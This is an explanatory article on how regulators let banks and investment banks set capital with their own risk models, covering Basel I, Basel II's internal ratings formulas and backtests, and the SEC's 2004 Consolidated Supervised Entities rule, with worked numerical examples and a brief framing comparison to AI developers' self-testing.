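# Supervision built on firms' own risk models: the SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities program, Basel II and the lessons for AI

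## Why would a regulator let a firm measure its own risk?

Under model-based capital regulation, a public agency decides how safe a bank must be, and the bank's own statistical model measures its risk. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, published its second international accord, Basel II, which let large banks use their own estimates of loan risk in calculating their required capital. The same year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened its voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) program, which let the largest investment banks compute their capital with their own risk models. The SEC closed the program in September 2008, during the financial crisis. Governments now face a similar choice with the companies that build the most capable AI models, because much of what officials know about a model's dangers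 comes from the developer's own tests.

Officials had reasons for handing over the measurement, and most of those reasons come from the failings of the rule that Basel II replaced.

### Capital, leverage and risk weights

Suppose a small bank has $1,000 million of assets and owes $940 million to depositors and other lenders. The remaining $60 million belongs to its shareholders. This is the bank's equity, the main part of regulatory capital, which is the loss-absorbing funds that a rule requires a financial firm to have. If borrowers fail to repay $40 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss, but if losses pass $60 million, the bank can no longer repay everyone it owes.

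Leverage is total assets divided by equity, here 1,000 divided by 60, or about 17 to 1. It counts a government bond the same as a loan to a struggling restaurant chain. Regulators therefore multiply each asset's value by a percentage meant to reflect its risk. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets.

| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
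| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Loans to companies | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 650 |

The bank's capital ratio is its regulatory capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, or $60 million over $650 million, which is 9.2%. If the bank sold its government bonds and lent the $200 million to companies, its leverage would stay at 17 to 1, but its risk-weighted assets would rise to $850 million and its capital ratio would drop to 7.1%. Under a minimum of 8%, the bank would have to raise money from shareholders or shrink.

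### The 1988 accord and how banks got round it

The weights in the table come from the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now called Basel I. The accord had only five weights. Cash and the debts of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a weight of 0%. Claims on OECD banks had a weight of 20%, and home mortgages 50%, on the ground that such loans had led to very low losses in most countries. Nearly everything else, including every loan to a private company, had a weight of 100%. National authorities could use the fifth weight, 10%, for certain public-sector debts. International banks had until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8%, at least half of it in equity and published reserves.

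The Committee considered a plain leverage limit but preferred risk weights, which it thought would allow fairer comparisons between countries and more easily cover off-balance-sheet promises such as guarantees. A leverage limit also discourages banks from holding safe assets, since a Treasury bill uses up as much of the allowance as a risky loan. The Committee deliberately used only a few weights and warned that banks should not use them to price loans.

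For a while the accord seemed to work. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the same committee, found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They could not tell how much of the rise came from the rule and how much from investors, who could now compare banks using a common figure.

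Basel I required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of every corporate loan in its 100% risk class, even though banks thought some needed far more capital than others. Greenspan (1998), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in a speech, *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, that large banks' own estimates for individual corporate loans ranged from less than 1% of the loan to well over 30%.

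Suppose a bank has two corporate loans of $100 million each. Its analysts think the loan to a solid company needs $1 million of capital behind it and the loan to a shaky company needs $20 million. Basel I requires $8 million for each, or $16 million in total, compared with the analysts' $21 million. The bank now sells the solid loan and lends the proceeds to a second shaky company. Basel I still requires $16 million, but the analysts' figure rises to $40 million. The bank's reported capital ratio has not changed, and it collects more interest because weak borrowers pay more, but it is much more likely to fail. Greenspan called this "cherry-picking" and pointed out that it ends with the bank holding only loans for which 8% is too little capital.

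Banks sold the loans mostly through securitisation, pooling them and selling investors the right to the repayments. Jackson and colleagues put the non-mortgage securitisations of the ten largest US bank holding companies at around $200 billion in March 1998, on average more than a quarter of those banks' risk-weighted loans. These figures don't show how much extra risk the banks took on, because banks securitise for other reasons too, and Jackson and colleagues judged the research on risk-taking inconclusive. Greenspan defended part of the practice as a safety valve, because when the 8% rule required far too much capital for a safe loan, selling the loan let banks stay in a business that the rule would otherwise have made unprofitable.

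A 2017 post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs described a larger pattern in which firms found new ways to game each new capital rule and regulators then wrote another rule to close the gaps.

### Value at risk and the 1996 amendment

Basel I dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the risk that a borrower doesn't pay. A trading desk loses money mostly when the prices of its holdings move against it, and large banks increasingly measured that risk with a statistic called value at risk.

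Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. If a desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, its managers expect to lose less than $10 million on 99 trading days out of 100. One simple way to estimate a 99% VaR is to calculate what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 250 or so trading days and take around the second or third worst result. VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond that threshold might be.

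In April 1993 the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision proposed a standard set of charges for trading positions. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and the Committee agreed. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms. A bank had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, for a price move equivalent to ten days of trading, using at least one year of past data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the last sixty business days.

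If the desk's one-day VaR has averaged $10 million, the bank may multiply it by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR of about $32 million. The bank then needs three times that amount, about $95 million, in capital for its trading risk.

Banks complained that the multiplier was too high for models as precise as theirs. The Committee kept it for several reasons. Extreme price moves happen more often than the bell curve in many models implies. Past volatility can be a poor guide, because volatility and the links between markets change abruptly. Models use end-of-day positions and miss what happens in between, and none can adequately capture exceptional events. The Committee also let supervisors raise the multiplier for a bank whose past predictions had been inaccurate. For the risk specific to a single company's shares or bonds, it did not let a bank's model reduce the charge below half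 the standard one. So the regulators who first accepted internal models assumed the models would be wrong and added a margin for error.

The United States made the option mandatory in a rule published in the Federal Register (1996), which required banks with significant market risk to measure that risk with their own VaR models from January 1998.

### The case for internal models

Extending this from trading to ordinary lending was a much bigger step, since loans make up most of a typical bank's assets. Greenspan's speech is a good source for the case in favor, partly because he had doubts himself.

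Greenspan noted that the largest banks already estimated, position by position, the range of losses they might suffer, and set aside enough of their own capital to cover 99.9% or more of that range. They did this to run their business, and they knew more about their borrowers than any official working from a table of five risk weights could. He thought supervisors had much to learn from these systems and could not do their job without the best analytical tools available.

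Using internal estimates would also remove most of the profit from avoiding capital requirements. Banks sold their safest loans because the official charge was far above what they thought prudent. If the charge followed the bank's estimate, the solid loan in the example above would need $1 million of capital, and selling it would free only $1 million. Reported capital ratios would also be more informative. Greenspan gave the example of a bank that held 12% capital when its own analysis called for 15%, yet counted as well capitalised under Basel I. Safe borrowers stood to gain as well. According to a Cato Institute research brief, tying capital to actual risk ends the penalty that Basel I's flat charge placed on very safe assets.

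Internal models also let a regulator tie capital requirements to a chosen level of safety. Basel I had set its ratio at 8% without deriving it from any particular chance of failure. Banks themselves chose how small a chance of insolvency they would accept, then calculated the capital they needed. With internal models, a regulator could make that choice as a matter of public policy and leave the measurement to the people closest to the loans. A bank that got better at spotting and reducing risk would see its requirement fall, which gave it a reason to spend money on improving.

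Greenspan stopped short of recommending the full version. He said it could take a very substantial amount of time and effort, and he cited two Federal Reserve economists, David Jones and John Mingo, who doubted that the credit models of the day were reliable. Credit is harder to model than trading because there are fewer results to check forecasts against. A trading desk can compare its forecast with a result about 250 times a year. Loans default rarely, and they default together in recessions, of which a bank's records may contain only one or two.

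Tarullo (2006), in testimony to the US Senate, recalled that many large banks nonetheless urged the Basel Committee in 1998 to let their credit models determine minimum capital. The Committee refused, citing problems with data and with checking the models. It then spent years on a compromise in which supervisors wrote the formula and banks supplied their own estimates as inputs.

### Objections before the crisis

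Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who later became a Federal Reserve governor, was one of several people who thought the compromise still conceded too much. The plainest worry is that a bank has a motive to underestimate its risk. Say the small bank from earlier makes $6 million a year, a 10% return on its shareholders' $60 million. If lower risk estimates let it run the same business on $40 million of equity and borrow the other $20 million, the return rises to 15%, before interest on the extra debt. Each reduction in the estimate therefore benefits shareholders, and managers whose pay depends on that return.

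The best argument for letting a bank measure its own risk is that it needs accurate estimates to run its business. But once those estimates also set its legal minimum capital, the bank profits from understating them, and outsiders have to catch it. Greenspan mentioned pre-commitment as a promising idea for trading. A bank would state in advance the most it expected to lose over a period, hold that much capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. The penalty would give it some reason not to state too low a figure.

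*An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) was a reply to the Committee's draft by seven researchers, including Daníelsson and Embrechts. They focused on what banks could do within the rules and on errors in models built in good faith, and said little about deliberate misreporting. VaR marks only a threshold, so a bank can use options to move its risk beyond it. Two positions with a VaR of $1 million could have worst possible losses of $1.1 million and $100 million but the same capital charge. The researchers also cited tests in which common VaR methods gave estimates that differed roughly fivefold. They doubted that officials could keep up, since banks had hired teams of statisticians that regulators, especially in poorer countries, could not match.

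Their most original argument is that many banks using similar models can make a crisis worse. Weather forecasts don't change the weather, but a risk manager who sees danger in a market sells, and the selling pushes prices down. In calm times, some banks buy while others sell. In a crisis, banks with similar models get the same warning and sell together, so each bank's sensible precaution adds to the others' losses. The data used to build the models came from the calm period and are no longer much use.

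Daníelsson and colleagues cited two cases in which crowded trades fed a fall in prices. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as banks, hedge funds and companies that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to get out at once. In the stock market crash of 1987, institutions using the same hedging strategy, portfolio insurance, were all trying to make the same trades when the futures markets they relied on stopped working properly. Neither case shows that a capital rule caused the fall. The 1987 crash came before even Basel I, and the hedge funds and companies caught in 1998 were outside the bank rules. Daníelsson and colleagues relied on simulated markets for their claim that VaR rules themselves make traders more alike and can bring about crashes that would not otherwise happen. In the simulations, the rule stopped bolder investors from buying when cautious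 ones had to sell. The mechanism is plausible, but in 2001 nobody had observed it in a regulated banking system.

The response also warned that estimates of risk fall in good years and rise in bad ones, so if capital follows them, banks will lend too much at the top of a boom and too little in the slump. Its introduction ended with the words "Reconsider before it is too late." Yet it called handing risk assessment to banks beneficial in principle, and it agreed that capital should vary more with risk than it did under Basel I. It objected to VaR and to supervisors looking at banks one at a time.

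Other critics objected to the method of supervision itself. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, conceded that rules are hard to write and go out of date, but found four problems with a system in which officials check a bank's risk management more than its compliance with rules. Tarullo (2005) told the Senate that Basel II would be the greatest change in the regulation of commercial banks since the early 1980s, and reminded it that the changes made then had ended in the savings and loan debacle, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders. Three years later, during the subprime mortgage crisis, Tarullo (2008), in *Banking on Basel*, asked whether Basel II's way of setting capital was fundamentally misguided and recommended significant changes.

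### From Basel I to the end of the CSE program

The move towards internal models continued despite these warnings. Looking back in 2008, Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson described policymakers as generally growing more willing to rely on the private sector's own view of its risks.

- July 1988: the Basel Committee publishes Basel I. US agencies finalise their version in 1989, and international banks have until the end of 1992 to comply.
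- January 1996: the market risk amendment lets banks use internal models for their trading positions.
- 1998: large banks ask to use their credit models as well, and the Committee refuses.
- June 1999: the Committee publishes its first proposals to replace Basel I. A revised set follows in January 2001.
- June 2004: the Committee publishes Basel II, which lets large banks supply their own estimates of loan risk. In the same year the SEC opens the CSE program to investment banks.
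- 2007: Germany introduces Basel II and gives its banks a choice between the model-based approach and a more traditional one.
- September 2008: the SEC ends the CSE program.

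## How does a bank's own estimate set its capital under Basel II?

Basel II let a large bank supply some of the numbers that determine its capital, while regulators set the rest. The rules are in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel II* (2006), which combines the June 2004 accord with the 1996 rules on trading and the parts of the 1988 accord that stayed in force. In the introduction, the Committee called the greater use of banks' internal risk assessments a "significant innovation". It did not let banks base their capital on their full credit models, but it was willing to go further if its concerns about the models' reliability and comparability across banks could be resolved.

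### The three pillars

The Committee divided the accord into three pillars, the first of which sets minimum capital. Basel II kept the 8% minimum and the 1988 definition of capital, but changed how banks calculate risk-weighted assets and added a capital requirement for operational risk, meaning losses from things like fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. A bank calculates the capital for trading and operational risk directly, then multiplies it by 12.5 (100 divided by 8) so that it can add the result to the risk-weighted assets from its loans.

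Supervisory review, the second pillar, covers risks that the formulas leave out. The Basel Committee's *The Second Pillar* gives as examples too many loans to similar borrowers, interest rates moving against the bank's loans and deposits, and the business cycle. Each bank has to work out how much capital it needs for all its risks, and its supervisor reviews that assessment and can demand more than the minimum. Supervisors are meant to judge how well a bank manages its risks, but the bank's managers remain responsible for managing them and for having enough capital.

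The third pillar is disclosure. The Basel Committee wrote in *The Third Pillar* (2003), a draft from the year before the accord, that it wanted to encourage market discipline. If investors can see a bank's capital and how it measures risk, they can charge a risky bank more for its funding. The Committee made some disclosures a condition of using particular methods. But investors don't see the loan files, so if one bank's average estimate of default risk is half its rival's, they can't easily tell whether it has better borrowers or a more generous model.

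### Who supplies which number

For loans, the accord offers three methods. Under the standardised approach, a bank takes its risk weights from the grades that outside rating agencies give to borrowers, not from its own estimates. A loan to a government rated AA- or better has a weight of 0%, a loan to one in the BBB range has 50%, and a loan to one rated below B- has 150%.

The other two methods are versions of the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which a bank feeds its own estimates of loan risk into a formula that regulators fixed. The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank loses in a default, after selling any collateral and recovering what it can. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults, which matters for companies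 with unused credit lines. Maturity is roughly the number of years left on the loan.

| Number | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Bank | Bank |
| LGD | Regulators: 45% for ordinary unsecured loans, 75% for subordinated ones | Bank |
| Exposure at default | Regulators: usually the amount drawn plus 75% of the unused credit line | Bank |
| Maturity | Regulators: 2.5 years for most loans | Bank, by a set calculation, between 1 and 5 years |
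| Correlation, confidence level and formula | Regulators | Regulators |

If a company has drawn €40 million of a €100 million credit line, a foundation bank counts the exposure as €85 million, which is the €40 million plus 75% of the undrawn €60 million. An advanced bank can use a lower figure if its records support one. Mortgages, credit cards and other retail lending have no foundation version, so every IRB bank supplies its own estimates of PD, LGD and exposure.

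The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) calls banks' own measures "primary inputs" to the capital calculation, subject to conditions. How much these measures can change a bank's capital requirement depends on the formula.

### The formula for corporate loans

The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar* gives the capital requirement for a corporate loan, K, as a share of the amount owed. With the terms slightly rearranged, it is:

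K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × maturity adjustment

N turns a distance from the average of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, into a probability, and G does the reverse. R is the assumed correlation between borrowers.

The formula assumes that each company's financial health over the coming year is a random draw from a bell curve, and that a company defaults if its draw falls below a cut-off. For a PD of 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations below average, which is G(0.01). Part of each company's draw comes from the state of the economy, which all the borrowers share, and the rest is the company's own luck. R sets the size of the shared part.

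The formula then assumes an economy so bad that it should occur in only one year out of a thousand. This is the 99.9% confidence level, which enters the formula as G(0.999), or 3.09 standard deviations. N(...) is the share of borrowers that would default in such a year, and multiplying it by LGD gives the loss. The Committee subtracts PD × LGD, the loss in an average year, because it expects banks to cover that part with provisions (money already set aside for bad loans). If a bank's provisions fall short of its expected losses, it must deduct the gap from its capital.

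The regulators fixed R as well, using a rule that depends only on PD:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

R is close to 24% for the safest borrowers and falls towards 12% for the riskiest, on the assumption that a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons of its own. R is up to 4 percentage points lower for small companies. It can reach 30% for some commercial property loans, such as land and construction loans whose repayment depends on a future sale.

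The last term adds capital for longer loans, which have more time to go bad:

Maturity adjustment = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

M is the maturity in years. At one year the adjustment equals exactly 1, and it rises from there.

### What half a percentage point is worth

The calculation below is for a bank with €10 billion of corporate loans that have an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, first at a PD of 1% and then at 0.5%.

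| Step | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year at 45% LGD | €631 million | €440 million |
| Minus the average year's loss | €45 million | €22.5 million |
| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Minimum capital | €739 million | €557 million |
| Same result as a risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |

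The risk weights match the accord's table of illustrative values to two decimal places. Basel I would have required €800 million in both cases.

Halving the PD therefore cuts the bank's capital requirement by €182 million, or about a quarter. The requirement doesn't fall by half, mainly because the default rate in the terrible year falls only from 14.0% to 9.8%. The regulators' rule for R also reduces the saving slightly, because it sets a higher correlation when the PD is lower.

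The requirement is directly proportional to LGD, so an advanced bank that estimates 30% instead of 45% cuts its capital requirement by a third, from €739 million to €492 million. If it also estimates a PD of 0.5%, it needs €371 million, half the original requirement. The Committee set a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies and banks, but at that level, with an LGD of 45%, the same €10 billion needs only €116 million, of which €58 million has to be equity and published reserves.

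The numbers fixed by regulators matter just as much, and a mistake in them would affect every IRB bank at once. If the true correlation for the book with a 1% PD were 30% instead of 19.3%, the default rate in the terrible year would be about 22%, and the formula would give around €1.2 billion. R also doesn't depend on what else the bank holds. A bank that lends the whole €10 billion to hotels has the same minimum capital requirement as one that spreads it across the economy, and the hotel lender's supervisor has to address the extra risk under the second pillar.

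The Committee then multiplies the risk-weighted assets from the IRB formulas by 1.06, which brings the two requirements to €783 million and €590 million. The factor is the same for every bank, regardless of its risk or how cautious its estimates are. The Committee wanted total minimum capital across the banking system to stay roughly where it had been while still giving banks a reason to adopt the advanced methods, and 1.06 was its best estimate of the factor needed. In May 2006, after another trial run with banks' data, the Basel Committee (2006) kept the figure, partly because of the remaining uncertainties in the data.

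### Trading positions and the backtest

Basel II kept the 1996 rule for trading, which multiplies a 99% ten-day VaR by at least 3, so the desk with an average one-day VaR of $10 million still needs about $95 million of capital.

A bank gets to keep the multiplier of 3 by passing a backtest, a comparison of its model's past predictions with what then happened. The bank takes the last 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the days on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. (Ten-day results would be closer to what the capital is for, but a year has only 25 separate ten-day periods.) Each such day is a breach. The Committee sorted the totals into green, yellow and red zones:

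| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Charge for the $10 million desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $95 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $108 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $111 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $115 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $119 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $122 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $126 million |

A correct 99% model should have a breach on 1% of days, or an average of 2.5 in 250 days, though some years will have more by chance. If breaches are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more, which is why supervisors have some discretion in the yellow zone. It has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more, so a model in the red zone almost certainly has something wrong with it.

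The test is much worse at detecting a moderately wrong model. If losses exceed the reported VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model averages five breaches a year but still falls in the green zone about 44% of the time.

Even with the penalty, a bank can also lower its capital charge by understating its risk. Suppose the desk's true VaR is $10 million but it reports $7 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about 13 breaches a year, which puts it in the red zone. Its charge is then 4 times a ten-day VaR of $22 million, or about $89 million, compared with $95 million if it had reported accurately. The multiplier can rise by at most a third, so on the arithmetic alone any understatement of more than 25% reduces the charge. The safeguard is the supervisor, who is supposed to investigate a red result and can withdraw permission to use the model.

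The backtest, like VaR itself, does not measure how far a loss exceeds the threshold. Under the second pillar, the Committee required banks to supplement VaR with stress tests for conditions such as markets with no buyers, very concentrated positions and sudden changes in how prices move together. The results went into the bank's own assessment of its capital needs, which its supervisor would then review.

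### Operational risk

Banks had the most freedom with operational risk. Under the simpler methods, a bank held a fixed percentage of its gross income, for example 12% for retail banking and 18% for trading, so a trading business with a steady €1 billion of income needed €180 million. Under the advanced measurement approach, the requirement was whatever the bank's own system produced, with its supervisor's approval. The Basel Committee did not specify a method or statistical distribution because the techniques were still developing. It asked only that the result cover losses over one year at a standard comparable to 99.9% confidence, and that the bank use its own loss records, other firms' losses, hypothetical scenarios and the state of its internal controls. A bank needed five years of its own records, or three when it first moved to the approach. Five years of records are too few to estimate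 a one-in-a-thousand-year loss directly, so the result depended heavily on the scenarios and on the statistical distribution the bank's modellers chose.

### Approval and the use test

To use its own estimates under the IRB approach, a bank had to show its supervisor that it met a long list of requirements, both at the start and continuously afterwards. These included at least seven grades for borrowers not in default, written criteria clear enough for an outsider to reproduce its ratings, and sign-off on each rating by someone who did not stand to gain from the loan. Once a bank adopted the approach for some of its loans, the Committee expected it to extend the approach to the rest of the group, and the bank could go back to a simpler method only in extraordinary circumstances. Without these rules, a bank could have used its models for safe loans and the standardised weights for risky ones.

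These conditions let an examiner catch a bank that keeps poor records or sends each borrower to whichever rating system gives the best result. They help much less in judging whether the estimates are too high or too low. An examiner can confirm that a bank sorts its borrowers consistently and still not know whether the true PD of the fourth grade is 0.5% or 1%. The sanctions were mild at first. A bank that fell short could keep using its models if it followed a plan to fix the problem or showed that the shortfall was immaterial, though its supervisor was to consider asking for extra capital in the meantime.

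Under the use test, the Basel Committee required a bank's ratings and loss estimates to play an essential role in approving loans, managing risk, allocating capital internally and governing the bank. It ruled out any system that existed only to produce numbers for the regulator. A bank also had to have used a broadly similar rating system for three years before it qualified.

It works by making a false estimate cost the bank money. Suppose the true PD of the €10 billion book is 1% but the bank reports 0.5%, which frees €182 million of equity. If equity costs the bank 10% a year and debt 5%, replacing that equity with debt saves about €9 million a year. But if the bank also sets its interest rates as if the PD were 0.5%, it charges borrowers €22.5 million a year too little to cover their defaults, which is more than it saves.

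So the test works against a bank that keeps a low figure for its supervisor and a realistic one for its loan officers, if the supervisor looks at both. The Committee left a loophole by accepting that the two figures would not always match. A pricing model, for example, may need the chance of default over a loan's whole life. The bank had to document such differences and show that they were reasonable, and examiners had to judge whether a gap was larger than the technical reasons justified. Researchers later found signs that some banks did shade their estimates downward. The test does not help when a bank sincerely believes a number that is too low, since it will use the same wrong number everywhere.

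### Validation and data

Validation was meant to catch honest mistakes. At least once a year, a bank had to compare the defaults in each grade with its PD estimate, and it had to raise the estimate if defaults kept exceeding it. Internal audit or an equally independent function reviewed the whole rating system every year. The accord did not require an outside audit, but national supervisors could.

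The Committee required a bank's credit risk control unit to be independent, but mainly from the people who made the loans. The unit designed or selected the bank's rating system and also took part in validating it. Loan officers could not pressure the unit directly, but it was still checking its own work, and its staff worked for shareholders who gained from a lower capital requirement.

Even a completely neutral validator would struggle to spot an estimate that is too low, because defaults cluster in bad years. For the book with a true PD of 1%, the regulators' own formula and correlation give a default rate of about 0.48% in a median year for the economy. A few very bad years pull the average up to 1%, so the default rate is below average in more than half of all years. A bank that reports 0.5% will therefore find, in about half of its annual checks, that its estimate looks right or slightly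 cautious.

Estimates need a long record that includes some bad years, so the Committee required banks to have at least five years of data for PD and seven for LGD on corporate loans, ideally covering a full economic cycle. Banks also had to add a margin of conservatism, which was larger where the data were thin. But for the first three years of Basel II, national supervisors could initially accept two years of data instead of five for foundation banks' PD estimates and for all retail lending. A bank that started at the end of 2006 could have relied on only 2005 and 2006, which were very good years for lenders in most rich countries.

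The Committee noted that house prices can have very long cycles that short-term data may miss, so for the transition period it barred banks from using an LGD below 10% on home loans. The accord has a separate formula for mortgages, with a fixed correlation of 15% and no maturity adjustment. Even at the 10% floor, a loan with a PD of 0.5% gets a risk weight of about 8% under this formula, compared with 50% under Basel I, so €1 billion of such mortgages needs about €6 million of capital instead of €40 million.

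### The transitional floors

While Basel II was being phased in, an IRB bank also had to calculate its requirement under the 1988 accord. As a further safeguard, its new requirement could not fall below a set share of the old one, regardless of anyone's opinion of its model. The share was 95% in the year from the end of 2006, when only banks using the foundation approach could start, 90% in the next year and 80% in the year after.

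Suppose the €10 billion loan book is the whole bank, and ignore provisions and deductions. The Basel I requirement is €800 million, so a 90% floor is €720 million. With a PD of 1%, the bank needs €783 million after the scaling factor, which is above the floor. If it reports a PD of 0.5%, the formula gives €590 million, but the bank must still hold €720 million. The lower estimate saves it €63 million, and reducing the estimate further saves nothing more. At 80%, the floor drops to €640 million, and once the floor is removed, the bank can save the full €193 million.

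A floor like this limits the damage from a bad estimate whether the bank is cheating, mistaken or unlucky in its data, and a supervisor can check it without understanding the model. But the floor is only as good as the rule it is based on, and Basel I gave a 0% weight to the debts of every government in the OECD. The floor also applies to the bank's total capital requirement, so a bank with many high-risk loans could be well above it and still have far too little capital for its mortgages.

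The Committee meant the floors to be temporary, though it later introduced a permanent one. It was prepared to keep the original floors beyond 2009 if problems appeared, and it let supervisors set their own for banks that switched late, but it thought that floors based on the 1988 accord would become less practical over time. It also noted that national authorities could add a second measure, such as a leverage limit, to guard against errors in measuring risk.

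## What did the SEC's 2004 program change, and did it let investment banks borrow more?

Basel II offered its model-based methods to banks that already had a supervisor for the whole group. The largest independent US investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) had no such supervisor. At each of them, a holding company owned a broker-dealer (which trades securities for customers and for the firm itself) and many other companies in the US and abroad. The SEC regulated the broker-dealer, but no law put a US agency in charge of the holding company as the Federal Reserve was in charge of the parents of commercial banks. The main outside check on the holding company's borrowing was its credit rating, because an investment bank needed a rating of about A to keep its trading partners.

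### Why the program arose

In 2002 the European Union adopted a directive on financial conglomerates that required a foreign group to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group to a standard "equivalent" to Europe's. A US investment bank that couldn't show this faced extra capital charges in Europe or the expense of a separate European holding company. In *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), the rule that created the CSE program, the SEC estimated that such a company would cost each firm about $8 million a year.

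The firms also wanted capital charges based on the risk models they already used, which would usually be lower than the SEC's fixed charges. The SEC wanted to monitor the holding companies. If an affiliate went bankrupt, lenders might stop funding the broker-dealer too, and a parent in trouble might try to pull capital out of it. The SEC could not order a holding company to accept supervision, so it offered the lower charges only to firms whose holding companies agreed to be supervised.

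The SEC proposed the rule in October 2003 and received 20 comment letters, most of them in favor. One commenter questioned using models if they would lower broker-dealers' capital, and a few doubted the SEC's legal authority to adopt the rule. The commissioners approved it unanimously on April 28, 2004, and it took effect that August.

### Net capital before 2004

The net capital rule requires a broker-dealer to keep enough liquid assets that, if it gets into trouble, it can close in an orderly way and repay its customers. In July 2009 the GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set out how a firm calculates the figure:

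1. Start with the broker-dealer's equity, its assets minus its liabilities.
2. Add certain subordinated debt, which the firm repays only after its other debts.
3. Subtract the full value of assets that are hard to turn into cash, such as buildings, unsecured loans to trading partners and securities with no ready market. What remains is roughly the firm's tentative net capital.
4. Subtract a fixed percentage, called a haircut, from the value of each remaining security. The haircut was 15% for a portfolio of shares and 6% for a 30-year Treasury bond. What remains is net capital.
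5. Compare net capital with the required minimum. For most broker-dealers that carry customer accounts, the minimum was $250,000 or 2% of what the rule calls aggregate debit items, whichever was greater. These items are mainly money that customers owe the firm, for example on loans to buy shares.

The last step doesn't depend on the firm's total assets. A broker-dealer whose customers owe it $50 billion needs $1 billion of net capital whether it has $100 billion or $500 billion of assets. The haircuts in step 4 tie capital to the firm's own trading positions. If a firm has $3 billion available to cover haircuts that average 1%, it can hold $300 billion of securities.

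### Net capital with a firm's own models

The 2004 rule kept the five steps but let approved firms change the third and fourth.

| Item | Standard rule | Alternative for CSE firms |
|---|---|---|
| Securities with no ready market | Subtract the full value | Keep them in tentative net capital, then subtract the model's charge |
| Unsecured money owed on derivatives | Subtract the full value | Keep it in, then subtract a credit charge |
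| Other securities | Subtract a fixed haircut | Subtract ten-day 99% VaR times at least 3 |
| Minimum net capital | 2% of customer debts, or $250,000 | The same test, but never less than $500 million |
| Minimum tentative net capital | No separate minimum | $1 billion, with notice to the SEC below $5 billion |

The VaR terms matched the ones the Basel Committee set in 1996. The credit charge also followed Basel. A firm took what a trading partner owed it, added an allowance for how much that debt might grow, and multiplied the total by a risk weight and then by 8%. If a partner with a 50% weight owed $100 million without collateral, the standard rule subtracted the whole $100 million, while the new rule subtracted $4 million plus 4% of the allowance for growth. Firms faced further charges if they had too much at stake with one partner or with all partners combined.

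In the final rule, the SEC gave way on several points that the firms had objected to. It dropped its plans to phase in the VaR models over at least 18 months and to bar them in most cases for securities with no ready market and for bonds below investment grade. It also raised the level of total unsecured derivatives exposure at which a firm would face an extra charge, from 15% of tentative net capital to 50%. Because these changes could mean smaller deductions than it had first proposed, the SEC added the $5 billion notice requirement.

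Suppose a broker-dealer owns $100 million of a mortgage-backed security (a claim on the repayments from a pool of home loans) that has no ready market. The security's recorded price usually moves by about 0.3% a day (one standard deviation), and the firm's model assumes that these moves follow a bell curve.

| Step | Standard rule | VaR model |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $100 million | $100 million |
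| One-day 99% VaR (2.33 × 0.3%) | | $0.7 million |
| Ten-day VaR (× √10) | | $2.2 million |
| Times the multiplier of 3 | | $6.6 million |
| Subtracted from capital | $100 million | $6.6 million |
| Still counts as net capital | $0 | $93.4 million |

If the model left out the risk specific to that one security, the SEC would set an additional deduction. Otherwise, the firm's net capital would rise by $93.4 million although nothing about the security had changed. If the price then fell by 20%, the loss would be three times the deduction. The weak point is the 0.3%, because a security that rarely trades has few recorded prices, and those tend to move smoothly since they are estimates. The firms conceded in their comment letters that such positions might lack enough history for accurate modelling. The SEC accepted their argument that each firm should instead have to show that its model captured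 the risk.

The models raised some deductions. For $100 million of ordinary shares that typically move 1% a day, the same calculation gives a deduction of $22 million, compared with $15 million under the fixed haircut. The reductions came from illiquid assets, derivatives and large books of offsetting positions, because the models give firms more credit for hedges than fixed percentages do.

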